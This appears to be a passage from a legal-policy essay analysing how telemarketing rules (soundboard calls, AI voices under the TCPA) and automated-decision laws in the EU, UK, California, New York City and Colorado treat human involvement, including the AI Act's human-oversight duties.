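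The option to break in also becomes much less useful when an agent handles several calls at once. An agent with three calls who speaks to a confused customer for a minute has to neglect the other two people, who may be asking questions or trying to end their calls.

An agent handling one call does well on the four questions used earlier to test human involvement. The agent can change what the customer hears, knows what the customer said, has time to respond, and wants the conversation to go well. An agent handling three calls at once misses much of what each customer says and has little time to respond. The industry's claim that a human controls every clip is equally true in both cases, so a regulator can't use it to distinguish between the two kinds of call center.

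In the years after Greisman's letter, the FTC received complaints that soundboard calls did not give people appropriate answers, even when they asked for a live agent. Its staff also received evidence that agents were handling several calls at once. Complaints come mostly from people whose calls went badly, so they cannot show how many agents did the job properly. The evidence of simultaneous calls matters more because it contradicted the understanding of soundboard on which the 2009 letter was based.

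### The FTC staff change their minds

After meeting trade groups and collecting data, the staff withdrew the 2009 letter in November 2016. They said they had seen "widespread use" of soundboard in ways that did not amount to a normal two-way conversation with a live person. They also said soundboard calls "deliver a prerecorded message" under the rule's plain language. Companies had until 12 May 2017 to comply.

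These two reasons support different rules. If the problem was agents handling several calls at once, the staff could have kept the exception and limited each agent to one call at a time. If the reason was the rule's wording, even the most attentive agent needs the customer's written consent before playing a clip. The staff's new position covered outbound telemarketing calls that used soundboard, regardless of how many calls an agent handled at once.

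The textual reason seems clearly stronger. A sentence that someone recorded last month is prerecorded regardless of who plays it or why. Limiting each agent to one call at a time would have kept the better version of soundboard legal, but customers could not have told whether a company was obeying the limit. A slow or odd reply might come from an overloaded agent or a bad one, and the FTC would have needed the company's records to find out which.

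The industry still had a legitimate complaint, since the wording had been just as plain in 2009 and companies had built businesses on the staff's earlier answer. The Soundboard Association, a trade group, petitioned the Supreme Court unsuccessfully. In a supporting brief, Shuster and Skilliter (2019) argued that the staff's letter banned a beneficial technology and forced call centers to either eliminate lawful jobs or risk a "ruinous" enforcement action.

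The association had sued in January 2017. It argued that the FTC should have sought public comment before changing its position, and that the rule treated speech unequally because charities needed written consent to play recordings to strangers but not to past donors. The trial court rejected both arguments. It treated the first as a question of procedure and did not consider whether the staff was right to reverse its position.

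In April 2018 the federal appeals court in Washington dismissed the case on a different ground, holding that the letter was nonbinding staff advice and so there was no final FTC decision to review. One judge dissented, The National Law Review reports. The case ended without a ruling on whether a human's choice of clips makes any difference. The outcome was hard on the industry, because the trial court had found that the letter effectively barred soundboard from outbound sales calls.

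### Soundboard under the TCPA

NorthStar, an alarm company, and Yodel, a soundboard provider, asked the FCC to rule that the TCPA's restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices did not cover soundboard calls. Yodel stressed that its agents were on the line from the start of each call, according to Manatt's *Sounding Out Stakeholders on Soundboard Technology*. Yodel also argued that the act covered only messages recorded in their entirety, and that its clips were different because a human operator selected them in real time.

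The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) replied in its *Yodel Petition Comments* that the act covers any call using a prerecorded voice, whether the caller plays one long recording or several short ones. It also cited *Braver v. NorthStar*, a 2019 decision in which an Oklahoma federal court held that soundboard calls needed consent. In another filing, the NCLC pointed out that existing rules require recorded sales calls to include an interactive way to opt out, so interaction alone can't take a call outside the restriction.

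The FCC's consumer bureau denied both petitions in December 2020. The ruling was about calls to homes, but the law firm Mintz (2021) notes that the TCPA uses the same phrase, "artificial or prerecorded voice", for calls to cell phones. The TCPA therefore covers more soundboard calls than the TSR. The FTC staff had said that political and survey calls using soundboard were still allowed under the TSR, but under the FCC's reasoning such calls to a cell phone need consent.

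### The FCC's ruling on AI voices

In January 2024, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a call in which an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice suggested they skip the state's primary. The FCC had already begun an inquiry into AI and robocalls, and in February it ruled that the TCPA's restriction covers current AI technologies that generate human voices.

The FCC's *Implications of Artificial Intelligence Technologies on Protecting Consumers from Unwanted Robocalls* (2024) classifies AI-generated voices as "artificial" because "a person is not speaking them". Callers who use them therefore need consent, which must be in writing for sales calls, and must say at the start who is responsible for the call. The agency refused to exempt technologies that claim to provide the equivalent of a live agent. It relied on the soundboard ruling, under which calls remain restricted even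 when a live agent picks the recordings, and reasoned that the same logic should apply to AI that imitates a person to interact with the customer.

A caller could argue that AI agents might solve the problems with soundboard calls. Software can listen to every customer at once and give each one a relevant answer. It could also respond immediately to everyone who picks up, so nobody would hear dead air. The FCC acknowledged that not every AI call is deceptive or annoying, but said people can decide for themselves whether to consent.

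That answer is persuasive, partly because a good AI agent would increase the number of calls. A person can hold only one spoken conversation at a time, which limits how many people a company can bother in a day. An AI system could talk to thousands of people at once if the company paid for enough computing. A polite, well-informed AI caller may be welcome once, but much less so when fifty companies can afford to use one.

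### What courts may do with it

Since *McLaughlin*, the FCC's ruling has carried less weight in court than it did in 2024. A judge hearing a lawsuit about an AI voice agent must decide independently what "artificial" means, and the act does not define the term.

The FCC's answer seems likely to survive that change in straightforward cases, because a computer-generated voice is artificial in the ordinary sense of the word. The agency also cited *Trim v. Reward Zone* (2023), in which the Ninth Circuit said an artificial voice includes "a sound resembling a human voice that is originated by artificial intelligence". But *Trim* was about text messages, so the court did not have to decide a dispute over an AI speaker. On soundboard calls, *Braver* is useful evidence because the Oklahoma court reached its result more than a year before the FCC's bureau ruled.

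Calls that mix a live speaker with computer-generated sound will be harder to classify. Suppose a live agent speaks and software changes the agent's accent before the customer hears it. The FCC's explanation that AI voices are artificial because nobody speaks them suggests that this voice is not artificial, since the agent is speaking the words. But its description of technologies that "resemble human voices" suggests that the voice is artificial, since a computer is generating the sound.

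### The proposal to disclose AI calls

In August 2024, under the same title as its earlier ruling, the FCC proposed to define an "AI-generated call" and require callers to disclose it. A caller would have to:

- tell people, when asking for their consent to artificial or prerecorded calls, that this may include AI-generated calls
- say at the beginning of each call using an AI-generated voice that it is using the technology

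The definition covered voices and texts made with "computational technology or other machine learning", which could describe an old text-to-speech program as well as a modern AI agent. The FCC asked whether it needed a definition at all, since the act already covers artificial voices. It also asked whether callers could rely on existing consent for recorded calls to make AI calls. If so, someone who had agreed years earlier to recorded appointment reminders could get a call from an AI agent without giving new consent.

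The existing rule requires callers to identify themselves but not to say what technology they are using. Someone who hears a convincing AI voice may never suspect that the call was unlawful, and the TCPA depends heavily on lawsuits by the people called. The proposal would have addressed this weakness by requiring disclosure at the start of the call. It offered less protection against texts, because it covered only those sent with an autodialer, and few texting systems meet that definition after *Duguid*.

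By late 2026 the FCC had apparently neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal. It had shifted its focus toward cutting rules. When it questioned the abandoned-call limit in October 2025, it also proposed changing the telephone-number disclosure required in prerecorded calls, according to Kelley Drye's *Look Who's Calling*.

In August 2026 the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked the FCC to let political groups call cell phones with artificial or prerecorded voices without consent. The group said this would help campaigns reach voters in more languages and make polls more accurate (Swenson, *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms*, 2026). Consumer advocates objected that the change could spread deepfakes of familiar voices before the November elections (Rouzer, *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, 2026). When the comment period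 closed in October, an FCC spokesperson said the agency had no plans to issue an order (EconoTimes, *Schumer Urges FCC to Reject AI Political Calls as Comment Period Closes*, 2026).

### A rule about the voice

A company could avoid the FCC's human-intervention test for autodialers by paying someone to click. The restriction on artificial and prerecorded voices is harder to avoid because it concerns what the person called hears. A call that uses a recording needs consent even if someone chooses the number, starts the call and picks every clip. A group that wants to use AI voices without consent therefore gains little by adding staff. It has to ask for an exemption, as the Club for Growth did, and its opponents get a chance to object.

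The restriction still depends on a human in one respect, since live speech takes a call outside it. On the FCC's reasoning, common arrangements come out like this:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the words | Artificial or prerecorded voice? |
|---|---|---|
| A clicker agent starts the call and a closer talks | The closer | No |
| An agent plays soundboard clips | The agent, from a fixed set | Yes |
| An AI agent talks | Software | Yes |
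| A person reads out lines that software writes | Software | No |
| A person with a speech disability uses a synthetic voice | That person | Yes, unless an exemption applies |

The last two rows show that the restriction has little to do with human judgment. It does not cover a call in which a person reads a computer's words aloud, even if that person decides nothing. Yet someone with a speech disability who makes every decision about a call may still need consent to make it. The FCC recognized this problem and included an exemption for such callers in its 2024 proposal.

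Requiring a person to read aloud is harder to reduce to a formality than requiring a click. A clicker agent who launches 360 calls an hour starts 108 conversations if 30 percent of people answer. Someone who has to speak for three minutes in each conversation can hold only 20 an hour, even if software supplies every word. Requiring a live voice therefore limits the number of calls, although it does not ensure that the speaker can help anyone.

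The restriction also depends on how the caller produces the voice, which the listener may be unable to tell, since an AI agent may sound human and a live person may sound recorded. In Troutman's *What is a Prerecorded Call under the TCPA?*, a lawyer for callers describes a 2019 decision that treated even a recorded request to hold as a prerecorded call. On that view, a few recorded seconds can bring a call under the restriction even if the caller intends a live agent to do the rest of the talking.

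The NCLC cited a Senate statement that playing a recording does not violate the act if a live caller has first obtained the person's express consent. The live caller then has a clear purpose, which is to give the person a chance to refuse before the recording starts.

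## AI laws that apply only when no human decides

A telemarketer could avoid the autodialer restriction on a call by paying someone to click. Several laws on AI and personal data have rules on automated decisions that likewise apply only when no human decides. A bare click probably wouldn't exempt a decision from any of the five laws in this section. But the company making the decision usually judges for itself whether a human did enough, and the person it turned down has little chance of finding out.

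The same case can test all five. An employer has 300 applicants for a job. Software from an outside vendor scores and ranks them, and a recruiter, Marta, sees the ranked names and scores. She clicks "Confirm", which invites the top 20 to an interview and rejects the other 280. She has the power to reorder the list but has not opened any of the applications.

### "Solely" in the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing". On Baum and Laux's reading, Marta's click could be enough to take the rejections outside it. The EU's data-protection authorities disagree, and state in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions that a company cannot avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and someone who routinely applies the machine's output without influencing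 the result does not count. Cornelia Kutterer, an AI researcher interviewed by Andrews in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, also takes the GDPR to require a "meaningful" level of involvement.

The EU's highest court closed a different loophole in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit bureau whose scores predict whether people will repay their debts. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied information and that the lender had made the decision. The lender could say that an employee had decided. Article 22 would then have applied to neither company, although a German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost every case.

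The EU court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges were worried about a gap in protection if SCHUFA's calculation did not count as a decision. SCHUFA would then not have had to explain to the applicant how it had reached the score, even though it could and the lender generally could not.

Under the ruling, if the score is itself the decision, a person at the lender who steps in at the end is too late to change whether the decision was automated. To avoid this, the lender has to rely less on the score, which usually means that its staff must look at other evidence and sometimes depart from the score.

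Marta's employer follows the vendor's ranking in every case, so the ranking itself would probably count as the decision. The court did not say how often an employer would have to depart from a ranking to avoid drawing "strongly" on it. The ruling also concerned a score that one company sent to another. An employer that builds its own ranking tool holds all the information itself, so the court's concern about a gap applies less directly. A rejected applicant might have to argue instead that the human involvement was fabricated.

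### The UK's "meaningful human involvement"

The UK kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU and has since rewritten its rules on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement". Anyone judging whether the involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, the automated evaluation of a person. The new provisions apply from 5 February 2026 and are not retroactive, according to Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*.

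The UK regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), published draft guidance on the change in March 2026. Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* says employers need a human who can influence the decision before it takes effect, who has authority to change the outcome, and whose involvement is "active and genuine". Marta meets the first two conditions, but her employer's argument fails on the third because she did nothing that could have led her to a different answer. The law firm Edwin Coe's *AI and recruitment* calls candidate-ranking tools "a textbook example" of automated decision-making.

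The UK also made the law less restrictive for the companies it covers. The old Article 22 generally prohibited them from automating significant decisions, with narrow exceptions. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) reports that the ICO describes the new rules as "a right of challenge with safeguards". Unless sensitive data such as health records are involved, a company may now automate a significant decision if it tells people about the decision and lets them comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it.

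This weakens the motive for employing a token human. If Marta's employer admits that its rejections are automated, it must offer a human review to those who want one. If 5 percent of the 280 ask, someone has to review 14 applications. To stay outside the rules honestly, the employer would have needed someone to consider all 280 beforehand. Many employers would find it easier to admit the automation, and applicants would then at least learn about it. Applicants whom the software wrongly rejected lose out if they never ask for a review.

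The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft guidance, refers to evidence that organizations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

### California's definition of a human reviewer

California has the most explicit test of the five. Its privacy regulations cover technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making in significant decisions, which include hiring, lending, housing, education and health care. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the technology's output to decide "without human involvement". Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes the definition of that phrase, under which a human reviewer must:

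- know how to interpret and use the output
- review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis

Marta fails the second requirement even if her employer has trained her well. She looked at the scores but did not analyze them or anything else. Because her employer is covered, from January 2027 it must notify applicants before using the tool, give them the right to opt out and to get information about its use, and assess the risks.

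A more careful recruiter could still leave most of the decisions automated. Suppose Marta reads the top 20 applications closely, drops two, and replaces them with numbers 21 and 22 after reading those too. She has exercised real judgment about 22 applications. The other 278 people were rejected because of their rank, and nobody read their applications. If each rejection is a decision about a person, as the regulations seem to assume, her work on the shortlist does not count as human involvement in those 278 rejections.

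The regulator, the California Privacy Protection Agency, rejected a request from some businesses to require only that reviewers be equipped to analyze outputs when appropriate, which would have meant that nobody had to review every result. The businesses also objected to the word "relevant", fearing that a reviewer would have to read everything. The agency kept the wording but said in *FSOR Appendix B*, a collection of its replies to public comments, that a reviewer need not analyze "all" information.

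Other critics thought the test was too weak. An earlier draft had covered tools that "substantially facilitate" a human's decision, and the agency narrowed this to tools that substantially replace it. Commenters warned that companies would add minimal human involvement to avoid coverage, as they said employers had done in New York City. Some proposed requiring reviewers to have enough time and resources as well as authority. The agency answered that analyzing an output already "includes devoting the necessary time and resources", and that a business "cannot self-certify out of coverage" if it uses the technology as the regulations define it.

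The first answer gives applicants an official statement to cite against an employer that allows ten seconds per file, though it would have been more useful in the regulation itself. The second answer is right about the law but doesn't explain how anyone would discover a violation. A business must first decide whether it is covered. If it wrongly decides that it isn't, it breaks the law, but it will send applicants no notice, and the regulations do nothing to reveal the mistake.

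### New York City and the weight of a score

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers to have certain hiring tools audited for bias every year, post the results and notify job seekers. It covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of how employers responded, explains that the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection narrowed this phrase to cases where the employer relies solely on a score, ranking or similar output, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions from other factors, including human judgment.

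Marta's click falls in the first situation, since her employer considered nothing except the ranking. But the second leads to odd results, because it compares the score only with each other criterion separately:

| Weight of the software's score | Other criteria | Covered? |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent | Interview, 50 percent | No |
| 28 percent | Interview, references and writing test, 24 percent each | Yes |

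The employer in the first row relies on the software far more than the employer in the second, yet only the first avoids the audit, provided it does not also use the score to overrule other conclusions.

The weights in a written policy can also mislead. Suppose Marta's employer counts the software's score and her rating equally, and she rates all 300 applicants 70. The software's score alone then determines their order, although it officially counts for half. An official could argue that a mark everyone gets is not a criterion at all, but would have no reason to object if they saw only the written policy.

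An employer can avoid the law without any such trick. The law firm Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes* explains that the law does not cover employers that ensure human managers play the "predominant role" in decisions. Employers can see this as simply following the rule as written, and in some companies managers really do decide. Bills in the state legislature would remove this limit on the law's coverage.

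### What 391 employers posted

For *Null Compliance*, 155 students at Cornell University acted as job seekers between 24 October and 9 November 2023, about four months after the city began enforcing the law. They searched for the required documents on the websites of 391 employers, and on the employers' LinkedIn and Indeed pages, for up to 30 minutes each. The researchers then checked the students' findings and, with help from the advocacy group Consumer Reports, emailed the employers to ask whether they had missed anything.

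| Employers | Number | Posted a bias audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertising jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 | 12 |
| Not advertising jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 | 1 |
| All | 391 | 18 | 13 |

Only 11 employers posted both. The sample came mostly from companies that had hired Cornell graduates, so it is weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The law also lets employers send the notice to applicants individually, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could have missed some notices. This does not explain the low number of audits, which employers must post on their websites.

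Five percent is strikingly low given how common hiring software is, but it is not a compliance rate. The researchers list seven possible reasons for finding nothing on an employer's website. The employer may not use such a tool, may have concluded that the law does not cover its tool, may not have heard of the law, or may still be looking for an auditor. It may also have commissioned an audit and kept the results private, sent its notices by email, or posted everything where a trained student could not find it in half an hour.

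Some of these are lawful and some are violations, but they all look the same from outside. If only 14 of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city used a covered tool, all of them posted their audits, but if 140 did, nine in ten broke the law. The students would have found the same 14 audits in either case. The researchers call this "null compliance", meaning nobody outside the company can tell whether it has complied.

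The replies to the emails show why more searching would not have helped. Of the 26 employers that answered, 23 said the law did not apply to them, two supplied audits, and one said it had stopped using its tools for jobs in the city. The 23 may well have been right, because the study found no vendor whose product fully replaced human discretion in hiring. Whether a tool was covered therefore depended on how much weight each employer gave it, and two employers with identical software could truthfully give different answers. One employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer that its tool was not covered.

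Employers also have a reason to interpret the law in their favor. The fine is at most $1,500 per violation per day, or $547,500 a year for a single continuing violation, and the city relied on complaints to find violations. An audit that shows bias could help rejected applicants or federal officials bring a much larger discrimination case. According to the study, as quoted in Consumer Reports' *New Research*, lawyers may therefore advise that violating the law is "less risky" than publishing evidence for such a lawsuit.

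The published audits fit this suspicion. They contained 386 impact ratios, which compare how often a tool favors one group with how often it favors the most favored group. Only nine were below 0.8, a common warning sign of discrimination. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that line, and that some clients had paid for audits and then declined to post them. One employer had taken down an audit with two low ratios before the students started looking. This doesn't prove that employers were hiding bad results, since companies with fairer tools may have been more willing to seek an audit. Either way, the published ratios are a poor guide to hiring software in general.

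### The comptroller's audit

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit of how the city had enforced the law between July 2023 and June 2025. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the audit called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the city's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a compliance guide, reports that the comptroller's team reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, compared with the one the department had found.

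Such a large difference suggests the city could have caught much more under the existing law by looking harder. Still, these were instances of *potential* non-compliance, and 32 companies are too few to estimate a citywide rate. According to the comptroller's announcement, reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers did not disclose their use of AI or post audits. The students had the same problem, but they lacked the department's power to enforce the law.

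Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the city promised to adopt most of the comptroller's recommendations. Better complaint handling will have a limited effect, because applicants have to suspect something before they complain. People who get unwanted phone calls know about them, but an applicant rejected by software gets the same email as one rejected by a manager. An employer that considers itself exempt also omits the notice that would tell the applicant which one happened.

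### Colorado's test of influence

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but never put it into effect. In May 2026 the governor signed a narrower replacement, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). California's rules start the same day but have "vastly different thresholds" (Zweifel-Keegan, *A view from DC*, 2026).

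The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies when a tool's output "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor", meaning more than a trivial one, and it must affect the outcome, for instance by ranking, scoring or recommending. Human involvement does not exempt the decision. If Marta spent an hour on every application but also gave some real weight to the ranking, her employer would still be covered. The employer could avoid coverage only by reducing the ranking's role to a trivial one or dropping the ranking.

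The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (August 2026 draft) describes an employer that gives its software's score of a candidate the same weight as the scores from the employees who interviewed the candidate. Equal weight can keep a tool outside New York's law, but the Colorado draft uses this employer to illustrate what a covered company must tell a rejected candidate, including the role of any human reviewers.

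An employer covered by the Colorado law must give notice that it uses the tool. If the outcome is unfavorable, it must explain the tool's role within 30 days and, on request, offer "meaningful human review" to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must be trained, have authority to override the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output". An employer in New York or California might use a weak human review to argue that the law there does not cover it at all, whereas in Colorado the same review would fail to provide something the applicant was entitled to, and the applicant would know that the tool existed.

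Employers could still avoid the law, because it excludes tools that people use solely to summarize, organize or present information for human review. If Marta's vendor replaced the ranking with a one-paragraph summary of each application, and mentioned any career break first, the software could influence her a great deal without scoring anyone. Her employer would say that it used the tool only for summaries. An applicant could reply that choosing what to put first is itself an inference that influences the outcome, but that argument would be hard to win without seeing many summaries.

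"Non-de minimis" is also vague, and the attorney general has to clarify it by rule. *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (葉, 2026) reports that his office asked for comments on a low and a high threshold. An October draft added a presumption about when a tool has material influence. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce asks for the presumption to be narrowed to match the statute and complains that businesses will get the final rules only shortly before they must comply. The complaint about timing seems fair. The statute expressly lets the attorney general adopt presumptions, so the dispute is about how broad this one should be. A broad one would help enforcement, because an investigator can establish that a company has a ranking tool much more easily than how far its recruiters relied on it.

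Only the attorney general can enforce these duties. Until 2030, he must usually give a company 60 days to correct a violation before enforcing them, unless the company acted knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the law would require 0.4 of an additional full-time employee. With so little added staff, Colorado will depend heavily on companies to classify their own tools correctly, much as New York City has.

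### The five tests compared

| Law | Operative words | What takes a decision outside | Marta's click |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | Someone with authority really considers the case, and the employer does not draw strongly on an automated score | Probably covered |
| UK act | "no meaningful human involvement" | Someone who can change the outcome takes a genuine part before it takes effect | Covered, on the ICO's approach |
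| California regulations | "without human involvement" | A reviewer with knowledge and authority analyzes the output and other relevant information | Covered |
| New York City, Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace" | Another criterion counts at least as much as the score, and the score overrules nothing | Covered |
| Colorado act | "materially influence" | No human step is enough, so the output must be trivial or have no effect on the outcome | Covered |

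### The case for exempting human decisions

Almost every office uses software in its decisions. Requiring a bias audit because a manager adds up interview marks in a spreadsheet would be absurd. A condition about human involvement excludes such cases without requiring lawmakers to predict every harmless tool. California and Colorado also list excluded tools, such as calculators and firewalls. But according to Bloomberg Government's *California's ADMT Regulations Reshape the AI Business Landscape*, California's exclusion applies only if the tool does not replace human decision-making. The California agency was right to refuse a commenter's request to exempt decisions based solely on a calculator, since a formula that rejects every tenant below a certain income makes the decision as much as any AI model would.

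This argument supports some limit on the law's scope, but not necessarily one that depends on whether a human decides. Colorado's law excludes clerical and trivial uses based on how much the tool influences a decision. The drawback is that a company whose staff carefully weigh a score among many other factors must give the same notices as a company that follows the score blindly.

The better argument for an exemption is that it rewards employers for keeping people involved, which Colorado's law does not do. The National Law Review describes California's test as a "human involvement" exception that lets companies avoid "burdensome compliance activities". Suppose Marta needs five minutes to consider each of her 300 applicants properly and costs her employer $40 an hour. A real review takes 25 hours and costs $1,000. If being covered by the law would cost the employer more than that, it has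 a reason to pay for the review, and all 300 applicants get a human reader without having to ask.

But if the definition counted a click as review, the employer could get the same exemption for a few cents. If the definition is strict but nobody checks, the employer can save the $1,000 and still claim the exemption, risking a penalty if caught. If it would gain nothing else from the review, a $20,000 penalty would deter it only when the chance of getting caught was above 5 percent. Rejected applicants who never learn about the software do little to raise that chance.

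The exemption also rests on the assumption that a decision is less risky when a human takes part, which is why the California agency calls using these tools without human involvement "higher-risk". The assumption is plainly false for Marta's click, and whether it holds for an attentive reviewer depends on how often people notice a machine's mistakes.

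## AI laws that order human oversight

Having Marta review the software's rankings does not exempt her employer from the EU's AI Act. Software that ranks job applicants is in one of the act's high-risk categories, and the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 state that human involvement "has no effect" on that classification, according to Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high-risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High-Risk AI Systems* explains that the Commission takes this position because a reviewer cannot change a system's purpose or the area it is meant for. The act still requires human oversight of every high-risk system.

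Marta's click therefore doesn't create an exemption, but it might still be enough to comply. That depends mainly on Article 14, which concerns the "provider" (here the vendor that sells the ranking software), and Article 26, which concerns the "deployer" (here the employer that uses it).

### What the vendor must build

The official text in the European Commission's *Article 14* begins with vendors' general duty to make effective oversight possible, including through the system's interface.

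Under paragraph 2, the purpose of human oversight is to prevent or minimize risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, in particular risks that persist after the vendor has met the act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data quality. The overseer's job is hard because, if the vendor has done its work, the remaining errors will be fairly rare, and many will be ones that the vendor's own tests missed.

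Under paragraph 3, the amount of oversight must fit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context. The vendor can build safeguards into the software, specify safeguards for the employer to carry out, or do both.

Paragraph 4 lists what the vendor must enable the overseer to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, which the act describes as a tendency to rely too much on the system's output
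- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for instance with a stop button

This list covers whether the person can affect the outcome and knows enough to judge it, which are two of the four questions used earlier to test human involvement. It leaves out whether the person has the time and a reason to act, which depend mostly on the employer.

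The vendor of Marta's software could well comply with Article 14, since she can reorder the list and a decent manual would explain the scores. She has never opened an application, but the article is about whether the vendor made oversight possible. Apart from a special rule on biometric systems, it doesn't require anyone to review any output.

Schwemer and Koivisto object on Verfassungsblog that the article presumes "almost superhuman capacities" and that oversight may become an "empty shell". The first criticism is a little harsh for simple tools, because the words "as appropriate and proportionate" let a vendor expect less of the people who oversee them. It is fairer for complex tools, since a recruiter is unlikely to notice an anomaly in a ranking model that its own engineers can't fully explain.

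The duty on automation bias is odd because someone can know about a bias and still have it. A vendor could put a warning on the screen and an inspector could confirm it was there, but neither would know whether Marta had it in mind at the end of a long day. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue that the act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. Marta's deadlines, which the vendor does not set, are part of that context.

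### Two people for a biometric match

Paragraph 5 sets a much more specific rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces from a street camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it.

The word "separately" matters. Suppose the software produces 1,000 false matches and a typical reviewer wrongly confirms 10 percent of them. One reviewer lets 100 through. If a second, equally accurate reviewer checks those 100 independently, only 10 remain. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and accepts it without checking half the time, 55 remain. In both cases, the company pays two reviewers and records two confirmations.

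Even two careful reviewers may be less independent than this calculation assumes, because a pair of faces that fools one person is more likely to fool another.

The rule also has a large exception: it does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these areas could lead to an arrest or a deportation, so the exception could remove the check where people need it most.

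### What the employer must add

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires a deployer to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Marta's employer must also follow the vendor's instructions, monitor the system, and keep the automatically generated logs it controls for at least six months. It must suspend use and inform the vendor and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, but it is unlikely to find such a reason if its overseer never looks at an application.

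The employer must tell applicants that it is using the system on them, so the 280 people Marta rejects would at least know that software was involved.

Neither article limits how many cases an overseer may handle or sets a minimum time for each. If the employer gives Marta two hours for 300 applications, she has 24 seconds for each. A regulator could argue that "necessary support" includes time. The employer could reply that Article 26 preserves its "freedom to organise its own resources and activities" when it implements the vendor's oversight measures.

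The two articles also do not expressly require proof that Marta can detect a bad ranking. The vendor must make effective oversight possible and the employer must appoint someone suitable, but no one clearly has to show that the oversight works.

The vendor could fill part of this gap in its instructions. If the instructions limited a recruiter to 12 applications an hour, the employer would have to comply. But vendors have little reason to set such a limit, because a rival could sell similar software without one.

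Lawmakers had a good reason not to specify a review time in the act. The act also covers medical devices and credit scoring, and a minute may be enough to check one kind of output but far too short for another. The details have to come from guidance, technical standards or the courts.

### When the duties apply

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act less than a week before most of the high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August. The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), blames late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. According to the law firm Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, it entered into force on 27 July. It left the wording of Article 14 alone but changed when the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 14 and 26, apply:

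| System | When the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as hiring, credit and education | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 |
| Other older systems | Only after a significant change in design |

A system counts as "older" if it was on the market or in use before the duties began to apply to its category. According to the Omnibus, the relevant date is when the first unit of a type and model reached the market. A vendor that sells one copy of its ranking tool in November 2027 can therefore keep selling it without adding oversight features, as long as the design stays the same. Employers that use the tool are also exempt from Article 26, because the exemption covers all "operators".

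This rewards vendors for releasing a product early and then not changing its design. Many may find that hard because they update their software constantly, but they will have a strong incentive to argue that an update was not "significant".

### Spanish guidance and a draft European standard

Spain's AI supervisory agency has published a more detailed, nonbinding guide to Article 14 (AESIA, 2025). To address automation bias, it suggests that vendors include a "forced error" mode, which deliberately produces wrong outputs to test whether overseers notice them. In one example, insulin pump software proposes an unsuitable dose, and the doctor has to identify the mistake and enter the right one.

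A forced error tests whether the overseer can catch a mistake, which a warning about bias cannot do. However, the guide sets no pass mark, and it limits the mode to test environments because a deliberate error in a live system could cause a real one. That limit is sensible for insulin doses, but it means overseers will usually know they are being tested. A doctor who expects planted errors may read far more carefully than one who has approved 500 correct doses in a row.

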